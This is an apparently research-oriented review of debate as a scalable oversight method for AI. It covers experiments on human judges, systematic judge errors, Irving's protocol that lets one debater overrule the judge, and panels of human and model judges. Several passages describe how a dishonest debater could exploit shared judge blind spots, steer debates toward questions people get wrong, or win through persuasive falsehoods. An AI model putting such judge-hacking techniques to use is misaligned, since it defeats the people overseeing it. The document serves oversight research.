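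The lists of suggestions didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, while they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answer rose again after the research, even when the answer was wrong. Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One checked each question the model suggested and concluded that the answer must be right because everything aligned.

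Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, so a judge can reasonably become more confident in a particular wrong answer. But that shouldn't happen on average. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding none should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and finding one should multiply them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Over all wrong answers, the average change in the logarithm of the odds is

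0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.25 ≈ −0.31

The average is negative or zero whatever the two percentages are, so people who weighed their findings correctly should not have gained confidence in wrong answers overall. The rise therefore supports Recchia and colleagues' diagnosis of confirmation bias, though with only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading ones could have caused the rise. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the rise when participants first saw the model's answer, because someone who knows that a model is usually right should move towards its answer before checking anything, even when the answer is wrong.

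This study also has the best evidence on whether different people make the same mistakes, because the participants answered a common set of questions. Recchia and colleagues modelled the odds that participants assigned to the correct answer and estimated how much these varied between people and between questions. The odds were about 0.75 times the usual level for a person one standard deviation worse than average, and about 0.43 times the usual level for a question one standard deviation harder than average. The standard deviations on the log scale were 0.29 for people and 0.85 for questions.

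The question therefore mattered much more than the person answering it, which suggests that errors were concentrated on particular questions and that replacing one participant with another would have prevented few of them. Recchia and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the two standard deviations aren't enough to calculate how often a majority was wrong. Participants also had more in common than human biases, because they all read the same answer from GPT-4. But members of a debate panel would also read the same transcript, and a persuasive falsehood in it could mislead them together.

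Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debate. Their closest test was the pair of one-turn arguments in the preliminary experiment, and they limit their negative results to the simple methods they tried. They raise a problem for the more favourable debate experiments, which compare debate with an adviser who argues for a wrong answer half the time. Anyone who defers to that adviser is right only half the time, which makes deference a weak baseline. It is a much stronger one if the adviser chooses its own answer and is usually right, as GPT-4 was in their study. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten such an adviser with human judges and a leading model. The experiments by Rahman and by Carro don't provide one, because both assigned the adviser's side.

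### What the designs could detect

All three of these teams recorded judges' answers before and after some intervention, which shows whether it changed their minds. None of the teams asked the same judge the same question twice under the same conditions, so their results don't show how the same person would have judged the same debate a month later.

| Experiment | Same judge, same conditions, asked again | Several judges on one question | Debaters who searched for the judge's errors |
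|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | No | Some, grouped for voting | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | About four debates per claim on average | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, main study | No | 106 people on 48 questions | No debaters |

Rahman and colleagues' 448 debates covered a pool of 121 claims, so many claims probably had several judges. Their statistical models allow for differences between judges but not between claims. Counting how often two judges of the same claim were both wrong in the existing data would give a first estimate of how much of the 30% error rate came from shared errors, although the two judges may have seen different debates about the claim.

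No debater in these experiments adapted to its judge. Carro and colleagues didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed, and neither did Rahman and colleagues in their experiment with people. Khan and colleagues selected arguments before showing them to people, as did *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, but neither trained debaters.

Average accuracy on assigned claims therefore puts no limit on what a trained debater could achieve. If people always fail on one kind of question, and it makes up one in 1,000 of the questions that researchers might choose, a random sample of 121 claims would contain none of that kind 89% of the time. Even if the sample contained one, the average would barely change. A debater trained on many thousands of questions would have far more chances to come across that kind and could then steer debates towards it.

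The researchers also removed some moves that a debater rewarded only for winning might prefer. Rahman and colleagues discarded vague or outdated claims. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning, so that it couldn't exploit ambiguous wording. These are sensible ways to measure accuracy cleanly, but a debater rewarded only for winning would have good reason to be vague. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance, not the worst claims an adversary could reach. They note that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), consider the worst case crucial.

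## Protocols that tolerate errors in unknown places

Developers rarely know which questions people reliably get wrong, but they may be willing to assume such questions are rare. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) builds a debate protocol on that assumption. In a later comment, Irving suggests that a better protocol might make up for some of the systematic bias that ordinary debate inherits from the human oracle.

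Computer scientists solved a similar problem for faulty programs in the early 1990s. Their method removes systematic error almost completely, but it requires a mathematical structure that few questions put to human judges have.

### A program that corrects itself

Suppose a program P is meant to compute a linear function f, meaning that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y. The inputs are a finite set of numbers whose addition wraps around, like the hours on a clock. P gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of the inputs, the same wrong answers every time, and nobody knows which inputs.

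Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, found a way to get f(x) from P anyway. Pick a random number r and compute

P(x + r) − P(r)

If both calls return the right answer, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x). r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, so each call is wrong with probability at most ε, and the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This holds for every x, including the ones on which P always fails.

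For example, let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 99, and let f(x) be 3x, wrapped round at 100. P is right everywhere except at 41, where it returns 24 instead of 23. Asking P about 41 repeatedly doesn't help, because it returns 24 every time. With r = 60, the two calls are P(41 + 60) = P(1) = 3 and P(60) = 80, and 3 − 80 wraps round to 23, the correct answer. The method fails only when r is 0 or 41, because one of the calls is then P(41), so a random r has a 2% chance of failure. Taking the majority answer from five independent draws of r reduces the chance of error to less than 1 in 12,000.

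Averaging works here because the random r turns a fixed error into noise. P still makes the same mistake at 41, but whether the calculation uses P's value at 41 depends on a fresh draw of r each time. The debaters must not control the draw, since a debater who wanted the wrong answer would choose r = 0.

*Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) allows a much worse program P, which may be wrong on one input in eight. Each draw then gives the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, and the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the acceptable chance of failure. The majority answer is no longer guaranteed to be reliable when ε reaches a quarter, because a single draw may then be wrong half the time.

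The method relies on a property called random self-reducibility. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that this requires an easy rule for computing f(x) from the values of f at several other inputs, each of which looks random. Multiplication has this property, since one can multiply x by y by splitting each into two random parts and adding the four products of the parts, with a small correction for wrapping round. If the program gets at most one product in 16 wrong, all four are right at least three-quarters of the time. Multiplying matrices or polynomials over a finite field works similarly.

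### What ordinary questions lack

Questions in ordinary language can't usually be answered by applying a rule to the answers to randomly chosen questions. In the fraud example, a rule leads from the counts of flagged transactions to the share that is fraudulent, but the question determines which counts the judge has to make, so a judge who gets one of them wrong will get it wrong every time. Random questions are easy to draw, but no rule leads from the answers to questions about tax law and birdsong to whether a caffeine study is flawed. Rewording the original question at random doesn't help much either, because every version may depend on the same mistaken belief.

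Some precisely defined problems probably lack this structure too. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) show that if any NP-complete problem, one of the hardest in the class NP, had a self-corrector that chose all its queries in advance, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of complexity classes, and most complexity theorists consider such a collapse unlikely. The result doesn't rule out correctors that choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, and it doesn't apply to easier problems.

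Designers can sometimes add the structure to a problem by extending it to a polynomial over a finite field, where the values at different points constrain one another. Irving discusses this trick for prover-estimator debate, where it would produce as much independent evidence as desired. The protocol excludes it by requiring Alice to know how to answer every claim she makes, and she generally wouldn't know the values at the new points. A human judge would have even more difficulty, because the new points don't correspond to questions that mean anything to a person.

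### Failures by chance and failures by design

Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate, made a related distinction in 2016 between the reliability and the security of an AI system that acts on human judgement.

Reliability amplification reduces the chance that the system fails at random. If a task takes ten decisions and each has a 1% chance of being bad, nearly 10% of tasks will include a bad decision. Christiano's remedy is to take three copies of the system, let them talk, have each propose an action, and hold a vote in which each copy may approve several proposals. If each copy independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail together only about 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the other two have to recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

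Correcting errors by a vote among three copies of a system can be harder than in ordinary computing, where the working copies all arrive at the same answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies that pick good answers can't agree on which one to support, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. Voting also doesn't help on a question the system nearly always gets wrong, because all three copies will fail on it.

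Security amplification deals with those questions. Christiano measures security by how hard it is for an attacker to find an input that causes a failure, not by how common such inputs are. If finding one takes exponentially long, they hardly matter in practice, even though they exist.

His proposed method, meta-execution, splits each input among many copies of the system so that no copy receives all of it. Suppose the system fails whenever its input contains a certain phrase. If the copies parse a message word by word and choose their wording partly at random, an attacker who puts the phrase in the message can't be sure that any copy will receive it. The random wording serves roughly the same purpose as r in the linear example, because it separates what the attacker chose from what the system receives.

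But nobody has proved that this works for human judgement, and some weaknesses look hard to split up. Someone eventually has to weigh an argument that is more convincing than it should be. If a judge has a wrong intuition and can't say where it comes from, every copy may inherit all of it. Christiano still found the general approach plausible, but later added that meta-execution can't work on its own.

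### Bob's power to overrule the judge

Irving's protocol lets Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions, in the hope that he will choose the ones the judge gets wrong. It doesn't try to keep Alice away from those questions.

The designers assume what Irving calls claim G about the human oracle, H:

P[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution over questions, and the mass of a set of questions is the chance that a draw from μ falls in it. Claim G limits how many questions the judge gets wrong without specifying which ones. Designers may know about other errors, and Irving hopes they can deal with those by other means.

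Alice defends a statement and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob also chooses a classifier R, which returns 1 for every question he rejects and 0 for every other question. Two rules govern its use:

- Rewrite: if the debate puts a question x to H and R(x) = 1, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes.
- Infrequent: R may equal 1 on a set of questions with mass at most ε.

Bob can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and he will if it helps him win. According to Irving, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. That argument must hold up whichever questions Bob rejects and whatever answers he substitutes.

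A false claim can't meet this standard if G is true. Let E be the set of questions that H gets wrong. Its mass is at most ε, so Bob can reject exactly the questions in E and give the correct answer to each. The debate then proceeds as if the judge never made a mistake, and Alice loses. Bob may also find an easier way to win.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that nearly all flagged transactions are fraudulent. In ordinary debate, Bob has to talk the judge out of base-rate neglect. With this protocol, he can instead reject the questions on which the judge makes that mistake and supply the right answers himself.

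Bob's power also counters the blind spot in the caffeine review, where the judge overlooks the same flaw in all five of Alice's studies. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob has a reason to act on the flaw, because he can reject all questions about whether missing students matter and rewrite the answers. All five studies then fail at once, and he loses no more than he would by rejecting the questions for one study.

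### What robustness costs a true claim

Bob can use the same power against an honest Alice. Suppose ε is 1% and Alice correctly claims that most flagged transactions are honest. She plans to prove it with frequency calculations like the one on 10,000 transactions. There are many such calculations, on other samples or for other months, and any one of them would be enough to prove her claim. But together they have a mass of 0.5%, so Bob can reject them all, change the answers and win using only half of his allowance.

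Now suppose Alice has two more kinds of evidence, investigators' files on past flags and interviews with flagged customers. Each of the three kinds is sufficient on its own and has a mass of 0.5%, and their sets of questions don't overlap. Bob would need to reject 1.5% of questions to defeat her, but he can reject at most 1%. That covers only two of the three kinds, so Alice wins by arguing from the third. With only two kinds she would still lose, because Bob could reject both.

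The example assumes that the judge answers Alice's questions correctly. Claim G allows the judge to be wrong on 1% of questions before Bob rejects anything, and Bob can leave those errors in place when they help him. If the judge already misjudges two of Alice's kinds of evidence, she needs five kinds to be safe:

| Separate kinds of evidence, each with a mass of 0.5% | Share Bob must reject if the judge errs on none | Result if the judge errs on none | Result if the judge errs on two |
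|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | Alice loses | (only one kind) |
| 2 | 1.0% | Alice loses | Alice loses |
| 3 | 1.5% | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| 4 | 2.0% | Alice wins | Alice loses |
| 5 | 2.5% | Alice wins | Alice wins |

A true claim is therefore sure to win wherever the judge's errors lie, as long as its argument can survive errors on questions with a mass of 2ε.

Long arguments in which every step is essential are the most vulnerable, because Bob only has to reject one step, and a single question has almost no mass. Alice could protect some steps by leaving them to a computer, since Bob can only rewrite answers that come from H. He couldn't alter a machine-checked proof, but an argument that relies on a hundred human judgements would need a substitute for each one.

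Since many true claims will lose, a defeat for Alice is weak evidence that her claim is false. The designers could run a second debate on the opposite claim. If G holds, the two claims can't both win. If both lose, the system can report that it is uncertain. A developer deciding whether to trust a new AI system may find that report acceptable, provided the system doesn't give it for nearly every claim.

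### Choosing the distribution

An allowance of 1% could cover very different questions depending on μ. Irving considers both the natural distribution and the induced distribution.

A low error rate on the natural distribution doesn't make an ordinary debate safe, but it helps more when Bob can reject questions. If the designers use the natural distribution both for G and for the limit on R, the proof above still applies. Bob can reject all the judge's errors, however often debaters raise them, so a false claim loses. However, the protocol can fail on true claims about unusual subjects. If questions about AI alignment make up one in 100,000 everyday questions, Bob can reject all of them using a thousandth of his allowance, and Alice then can't win any debate that depends on human judgement about alignment.

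With the induced distribution, the questions that Alice regularly uses have more mass, so Bob can't dismiss a whole field as easily. Designers can also observe this distribution, whereas they may not know the natural one. But G then has to hold on the questions that debaters have learned to ask. The earlier judge was wrong on 1% of everyday questions but on 60% of those in debates, so with ε at 1%, G is true of this judge on the natural distribution and badly false on the induced one.

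Bob's rejections also shift the induced distribution, because Alice will avoid questions she expects him to reject. This changes how much is lost with each rejection, and designers would have to check G again. Irving stresses that G remains an assumption on either distribution.

### A snapshot called Cliff

Bob can't write R out in full. If questions are 100 bits long, it would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Irving gets around this with a technique from cross-examination.

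In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI arrived at cross-examination in 2019. People debated tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Dishonest debaters often escaped refutation by making vague claims and saying they had meant something else when an opponent attacked.

The team responded by letting an opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment just after the debater made the claim. This copy doesn't know what was said later in the debate, so it can't adjust its explanation to fit, and it can't confer with other copies. A liar must either settle every detail beforehand, which gives the honest debater a definite flaw to attack, or risk contradictory answers from different copies. The team could only approximate this with people, for example by using teams of two, but designers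 can save and restore an AI model's state.

Irving's protocol uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, to represent the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question x.
2. The designers take a snapshot of Bob. When they ask Cliff whether to reject a question y, his reply is R(y). They restore him to the snapshot before each question.
3. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
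4. Alice and Bob hold their debate. Whenever it puts a question to H that Cliff rejects, Bob can set the answer.

Because the designers restore Cliff every time, he can't be lenient during the check and stricter during the debate. He should also see only the question, so that he can't tell a check from a real debate. Alice and Bob both continue from the point at which Cliff was fixed and know what he will do, so Alice can plan her argument around his rejections.

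The check in step 3 needs answers only from Cliff, not from people, so large samples are practical. Suppose the limit is 1% and the designers disqualify Cliff if he rejects more than ten questions out of 1,000. If he rejects 2% of questions overall, he passes about 1% of the time. If he rejects exactly 1%, which the rules allow, he still fails about 42% of the time. Bob would have to stay well under the limit, or the designers would have to take larger samples and leave some margin.

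### Planning every rejection in advance

Cliff has to be ready before Alice makes her argument. Irving notes that this may require Cliff to work out a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

One simple policy for an honest Bob is for Cliff to answer each question himself, predict the judge's answer and reject the question if the two differ. If G is true and Cliff is always right, he rejects exactly E. This may be realistic for short leaf questions, because he doesn't need to foresee the debate. The policy fails when the right answer only becomes clear through long reasoning, or when Cliff is mistaken so often that his disagreements with the judge exceed the limit.

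Irving suggests it may be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how. The obvious way is to divide the allowance among the branches, but this is complicated by the many ways branches can overlap. Suppose Bob gives 0.5% to each of two branches, and both rely on the same set of questions about base rates, with a mass of 0.4%. If rejecting that set counts against both branches' shares, Bob has used 0.8% of his allowance on questions with a mass of 0.4%. If it counts against only one share, that fact has to be passed to the other branch. If one branch rejects the questions while the other accepts them, R no longer gives a single answer for each question.

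Limits on computing power cause a further problem. The equilibrium assumes that Bob can choose any set of questions with mass ε, but a bounded Bob can only choose sets that he can describe efficiently. He may be able to describe the judge's errors if they follow a pattern, such as base-rate neglect. If they have no pattern he can compute, he can't reject them all, while Alice only has to happen to find one that suits her. Irving's intuition was that something meaningful could still be proved for bounded debaters, but he wasn't confident.

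Irving was waiting for work on recursive debate, which appeared a month later as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Its protocol handles bounded debaters, but it requires Alice's arguments to be stable, and stability only protects against small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. A judge who always rejects a particular true leaf changes that leaf's probability completely, and this is the kind of error Irving wants a protocol to tolerate.

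### Penalising sensitive arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a protocol that lets Bob attack fragile arguments directly and also works with bounded debaters. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can then continue the debate on one subclaim, or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors among them. If he shows this, she loses.

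Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, when in fact no more than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she lists as supporting the assumption, he finds a false entry with probability at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one false entry could change the result, and Bob might need to check all 50. The protocol lets him reject such an argument without checking any of them.

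Li and colleagues extend this to any rule for combining subclaims. They use a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which a linear program computes from the rule and Alice's stated answers. In the example with two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4. The same program gives the probabilities with which Bob should pick subclaims to catch a lie at least 1/ρ of the time. Over d levels, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is one in 64, even though a tree with 99 subclaims at each step has 970,299 leaves. Repeating the debate raises his chance as high as the designers need.

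The condition on Alice's arguments is equivalent to stability, but the guarantee is stronger than in prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better on this class of problems.

The protocol treats the judge H as a black box whose answers count as true, which limits what it can do about systematic error. If an honest Alice knows that the judge will wrongly reject a few good papers, she can list them as unsupportive and still have a comfortable majority. But if the judge wrongly accepts bad papers, Alice can count them in her favour, and Bob can't overrule the judge. Only Irving's rule would let him do that, and Li and colleagues don't include it in their protocol.

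### How would anyone know ε?

Irving wants an assumption about people that researchers can verify by experiment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, commented on Irving's post that he couldn't see how an experiment would verify ε. For many of the questions designers want people to answer, nobody knows the true answers to compare theirs with.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes produce more accurate answers. A team with more expertise and time could answer a sample of the judge's questions, and the differences would give "some purchase on ε". This requires knowing μ, which he admits is hard. The sample needn't be huge. If the team agreed with the judge on all of 299 questions drawn at random from μ, the designers could be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 1% of μ. But the comparison misses every error that the team and the judge share,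 so it can only give a lower estimate of the judge's error rate.

Programmers can partly check a program P without knowing the correct answers. To test whether P is close to linear, they can draw random x and y and check whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). According to Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, if this check fails less than two-ninths of the time, P agrees with some linear function on all but at most that share of inputs.

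The limit matters, as an example from the mathematician Don Coppersmith shows. His function returns 0, 1 or −1 when its input leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 on division by 3. It fails the check exactly two-ninths of the time, although even the closest linear function disagrees with it on two-thirds of inputs. A program that computes 4x when it should compute 3x passes every time, because 4x is also linear. Warmbrand describes a second test that catches this mistake by checking how much the output changes when the input rises by one. That test relies on a known fact about f.

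Researchers could similarly check whether a judge's answers to related questions are consistent. Inconsistencies would reveal some errors, but a judge with a coherent but mistaken view would pass. To catch such a judge, researchers would need some questions whose answers they already knew.

Irving also suggested choosing ε based on competitiveness instead of safety. Designers would pick a field, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, and then lower it a little. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", though he expects developers to set other safety parameters the same way.

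This procedure finds the largest ε that the designers can use, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate. An ε that is too low still gives some protection. Suppose progress stops at 2%, so the designers settle on 1.9%, but the judge is wrong on 3% of questions. If those errors form three separate groups of 1% each, and any one of them would support a certain false claim, Bob can reject only one group and Alice wins with another. If the false claim depends on a single group, Bob can still stop her.

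This is more worrying when the field is automated safety research. Irving gives that field as a special case of the problem of human bias, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Many different arguments for a flawed scheme could appeal to that optimism, and Bob would have to reject all of them.

### The halting-oracle case

Dai also asked which kinds of claims have arguments that are robust to an ε-fraction of errors, and offered an analogy that suggests there may be few such claims. In the analogy, the human judge is replaced by an oracle that correctly determines whether any given computer program will eventually halt, which no program can do in general. The debate is about whether one particular program, T, halts, and μ is uniform over all programs.

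The oracle could settle the question with one answer, but Bob can reject T and every other program whose behaviour would reveal what T does, because together they are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. If programs are 100 bits long and a trillion of them are relevant to T, they make up less than one part in 10¹⁸. Alice then loses even though her claim is true and the oracle never errs, unless she can prove her answer without the oracle.

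Dai said he was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and he asked whether Bob really chooses the classifier after seeing the question. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε. But in Irving's published protocol, the debate starts with the question and the snapshot of Bob comes next, so Dai's reading appears to be right.

Making Bob choose first would help Alice. He would have to spread his allowance over every question that might come up, so he would rarely have rejected the few programs relevant to T. But it would also weaken the protection against false claims. Bob would choose the rejections that win him the most debates overall, and these might not cover the judge's error that a particular false claim relies on. He can defeat every false claim only if he can tailor his rejections to each one.

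The objection is more serious for human judges when the evidence for a claim is concentrated in a few places. Thousands of unrelated observations support the claim that the Earth is round, so Bob would have to reject a good part of astronomy, navigation and geography to defeat it. But a claim that a new AI system is safe may rest on a handful of specialised experiments. Under almost any broad μ, the questions about those experiments have so little mass that Bob can reject them all. Such claims are among those that developers most want to settle.

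Designers could instead measure errors as a share of the answers that a particular argument uses. Li and colleagues describe 2026 work by Chen and others on computations that still give the right result when a small share of the oracle answers they use are corrupted. That work concerns interactive proofs, in which a single prover convinces a verifier, but a debate could apply the same standard. If an argument used 10,000 human answers and still reached the right conclusion if any 100 of them were wrong, Bob couldn't defeat it by rejecting a few rare questions.

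The designers would then have to assume that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of the answers in each argument. This is a much stronger assumption than G, because a judge who is wrong on only 1% of all questions could still be wrong about all five studies in the caffeine review.

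## Panels of judges, diversity and weighting by confidence

Irving's protocol leaves the judge's errors in place and is designed to stop debaters from exploiting them. Designers could instead replace the single judge with a panel, in the hope that its members rarely make the same mistake. Extra judges add little when their errors are correlated, so the choice of members matters more than their number.

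### Different blind spots

Suppose five judges settle leaf questions by majority vote. Two are fraud investigators who neglect base rates but always ask who is missing from a file. Two are accountants who handle base rates well but don't notice when students drop out of a study. The fifth judge makes neither mistake, and so helps the accountants outvote the investigators on the fraud question and helps the investigators outvote the accountants on the caffeine study.

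Alice can still win on any question that at least three of the five judges get wrong. Suppose questions about base rates and about missing students each make up 10% of everyday questions, and all five fail on another 1%, such as whether 91 is prime. An investigator or an accountant is then wrong on 11% of everyday questions, while the panel is wrong on only 1%. But a debater who can steer every debate to questions in that 1% beats the panel as easily as one judge.

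A panel also gives a debater fewer blind spots to exploit if the judges' blind spots are independent. Suppose there are 100 possible blind spots and each judge has a 10% chance of having each one. A single judge has ten on average. The average number shared by a majority of the panel is 2.8 with three members, 0.9 with five and 0.09 with nine, so 91% of nine-member panels have no blind spot shared by a majority. But a debater needs only one, and a blind spot that most people have will appear in almost every panel.

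A weak bias that everyone shares can also matter more to a panel than to a single judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, arguments manipulated with anchoring, fallacies, jargon or extra length moved people's verdicts by 8.6 points overall. Each technique had an estimated effect of 7 to 11 points, though none was significant alone.

Suppose judges vote independently, and manipulation raises each judge's chance of siding with the liar from 50% to 58.6%. A panel of three, deciding by majority, then sides with the liar 63% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 96% of the time. But if 80% of judges would otherwise have sided with the honest debater, the same shift of 8.6 percentage points lowers that share to about 71%, and a large panel is still nearly always right. Majority voting therefore suppresses a small shared bias on clear questions and magnifies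 it on close ones, which gives a dishonest debater a reason to look for close questions.

### The case for juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, the three also predict that a majority vote will preserve any error the majority shares, however large the jury.

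They leave open how well calibrated jurors' confidence is, how much diversity a jury needs, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether people and models should serve together. UK AISI lists pooled judgments, confidence weighting and discussion as open problems for human supervision in general. Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on all four jury questions, though some of their experiments test them only loosely.

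### Voting after a debate

To study human voting, Carro and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 216 people who had judged debates independently. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. In a plain vote the majority decides, while in a weighted vote each person's vote counts in proportion to the confidence they reported, on a scale from 0 to 100.

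The table shows how many groups were right, split by whether most members started with a true or a false belief about the general topic.

| Majority's starting belief | Groups | Plain vote, before debate | Plain vote, after | Weighted vote, before | Weighted vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 36 | 24 | 30 | 26 | 31 |
| False | 36 | 7 | 15 | 7 | 16 |
| All | 72 | 31 (43.1%) | 45 (62.5%) | 33 (45.8%) | 47 (65.3%) |

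The number of groups with the correct answer rose by 14 under both voting rules, a statistically significant improvement. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method tested with people, but it produced only two more correct groups than plain voting.

Most of the 19-point gain came from the debates. The same 216 people improved by 13 points as individuals, and voting tends to magnify such a change. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

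3p² − 2p³

When each judge's accuracy p is close to one half, the majority's accuracy rises about 1.5 times as fast as p, so a 13-point improvement in individual accuracy should raise the majority's accuracy by about 19 points.

A vote among three judges was no more accurate than a single judge when most of the group started with a false belief. Of the 36 such groups, 21 still chose the wrong answer after the debate. The groups were right 42% of the time, about the same as the 44% for individuals who had started with a false belief in the single-judge experiment.

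These debaters did not search for arguments that would fool a panel, but researchers could add such a search without any training. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that choosing the best of as few as ten generated arguments is sometimes enough to produce judge hacking. Researchers could take the false arguments that win the most votes from one panel and show them to a second panel drawn from the same pool. If the arguments also fool the second panel, they probably exploit an error common in the pool.

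### Discussion before the verdict

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018) gave good reason to expect that discussion would help. Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked a live crowd to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then talked for a minute in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual estimates.

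Carro and colleagues found no such benefit. They had 127 people read a debate and answer privately, then join a chat room with others who had read the same debate. Each room had two to four participants and a neutral coordinator, and the discussion lasted three to ten minutes. The number of people who were right fell from 80 before the discussion to 79 after it, because six corrected a wrong answer and seven gave up a right one. Average confidence nevertheless rose from 66 to 71.

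The type of question may explain part of the difference. People estimating a height can each contribute a relevant fact, abandon a wild guess or settle on a number in between, whereas people choosing between two statements can only keep their answer or switch. Carro's participants had also all read the same debate, so they probably had little new to tell one another. Navajas and colleagues got their best result by combining several groups, while Carro and colleagues scored each person's answer separately after the discussion. Designers who want discussion could have several small panels talk separately and then combine their verdicts, which would also stop one persuasive member from swaying everyone.

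Another 105 people held their discussion with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were talking to. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance, and average confidence again increased by five points. Each model had to argue for one of the two statements and neither had a vote, so the participants in effect read a second, shorter debate instead of deliberating in a mixed jury. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models and people would catch each other's mistakes if both were free to decide.

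### Panels of language models

In panels made up entirely of models, Carro and colleagues could control the judges' starting beliefs by instructing each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. They gave one side a one-judge majority, 2 to 1 or 4 to 3. Each debate went before one panel with a true-belief majority and another with a false-belief majority. Uniform panels consisted only of Claude Sonnet 4 judges. For diverse panels, the researchers drew judges at random from five models and gave each judge a demographic persona.

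Larger panels were not significantly more accurate. With uniform panels, plain voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, while weighted voting was right 55.3% and 62.1% of the time. This supports the prediction that a vote preserves the majority's error. But half the panels of each size had a majority with the false belief, so the experiment can't show whether seven judges drawn at random would do better than three.

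Judges in uniform panels tended to conform when they discussed the debate. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the share of correct panels fell from 49% to 44%. Accuracy fell even in panels where most judges had started with the true belief, from 93% to 82%.

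In uniform panels of seven, minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer more often (16.5% of cases) than those with the false belief gave up a wrong one (8.6%). Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive, which would be a problem for debate. A less worrying explanation they offer is that the models may have held more firmly to the false beliefs they had been given. Panels of three showed a similar gap, but it was not significant after the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence.

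Discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels of seven, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in uniform panels of the same size. Diversity also reversed the pattern among judges in the minority, as 28% of those with the false belief corrected their answer and only 11% of those with the true belief abandoned theirs.

It isn't clear what produced this benefit, because the models and the personas varied together. The diverse panels were also nearly 11 points ahead before they read the debate, partly because their judges were less likely to adopt the false beliefs they had been given. Discussion may therefore have helped by letting models that already knew the answer inform the others. That would be useful whenever some member knows the answer, but it is weaker evidence that having different blind spots protects a panel when no member does. Carro and colleagues also didn't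 test diverse panels that vote without discussion, although this is the simplest kind of jury.

### Weighting by confidence

Weighting judges by confidence could help a panel because judges often have some idea of when they are guessing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had judges report probabilities so that they could express doubt when they had learned little from a debate. The researchers argue that debate remains useful if judges can at least avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong".

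Carro and colleagues tested whether confidence could identify the better judgments. In their pooled data, people's answers after a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.0% among answers with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75.0% among the 27.6% of answers with a confidence of at least 85. The answers below 85 must have been right about 56% of the time, so confidence did help to identify correct answers. But a quarter of the most confident answers were still wrong, and a developer who kept only those answers would need to collect 3.6 times as many judgments to end up with the same number.

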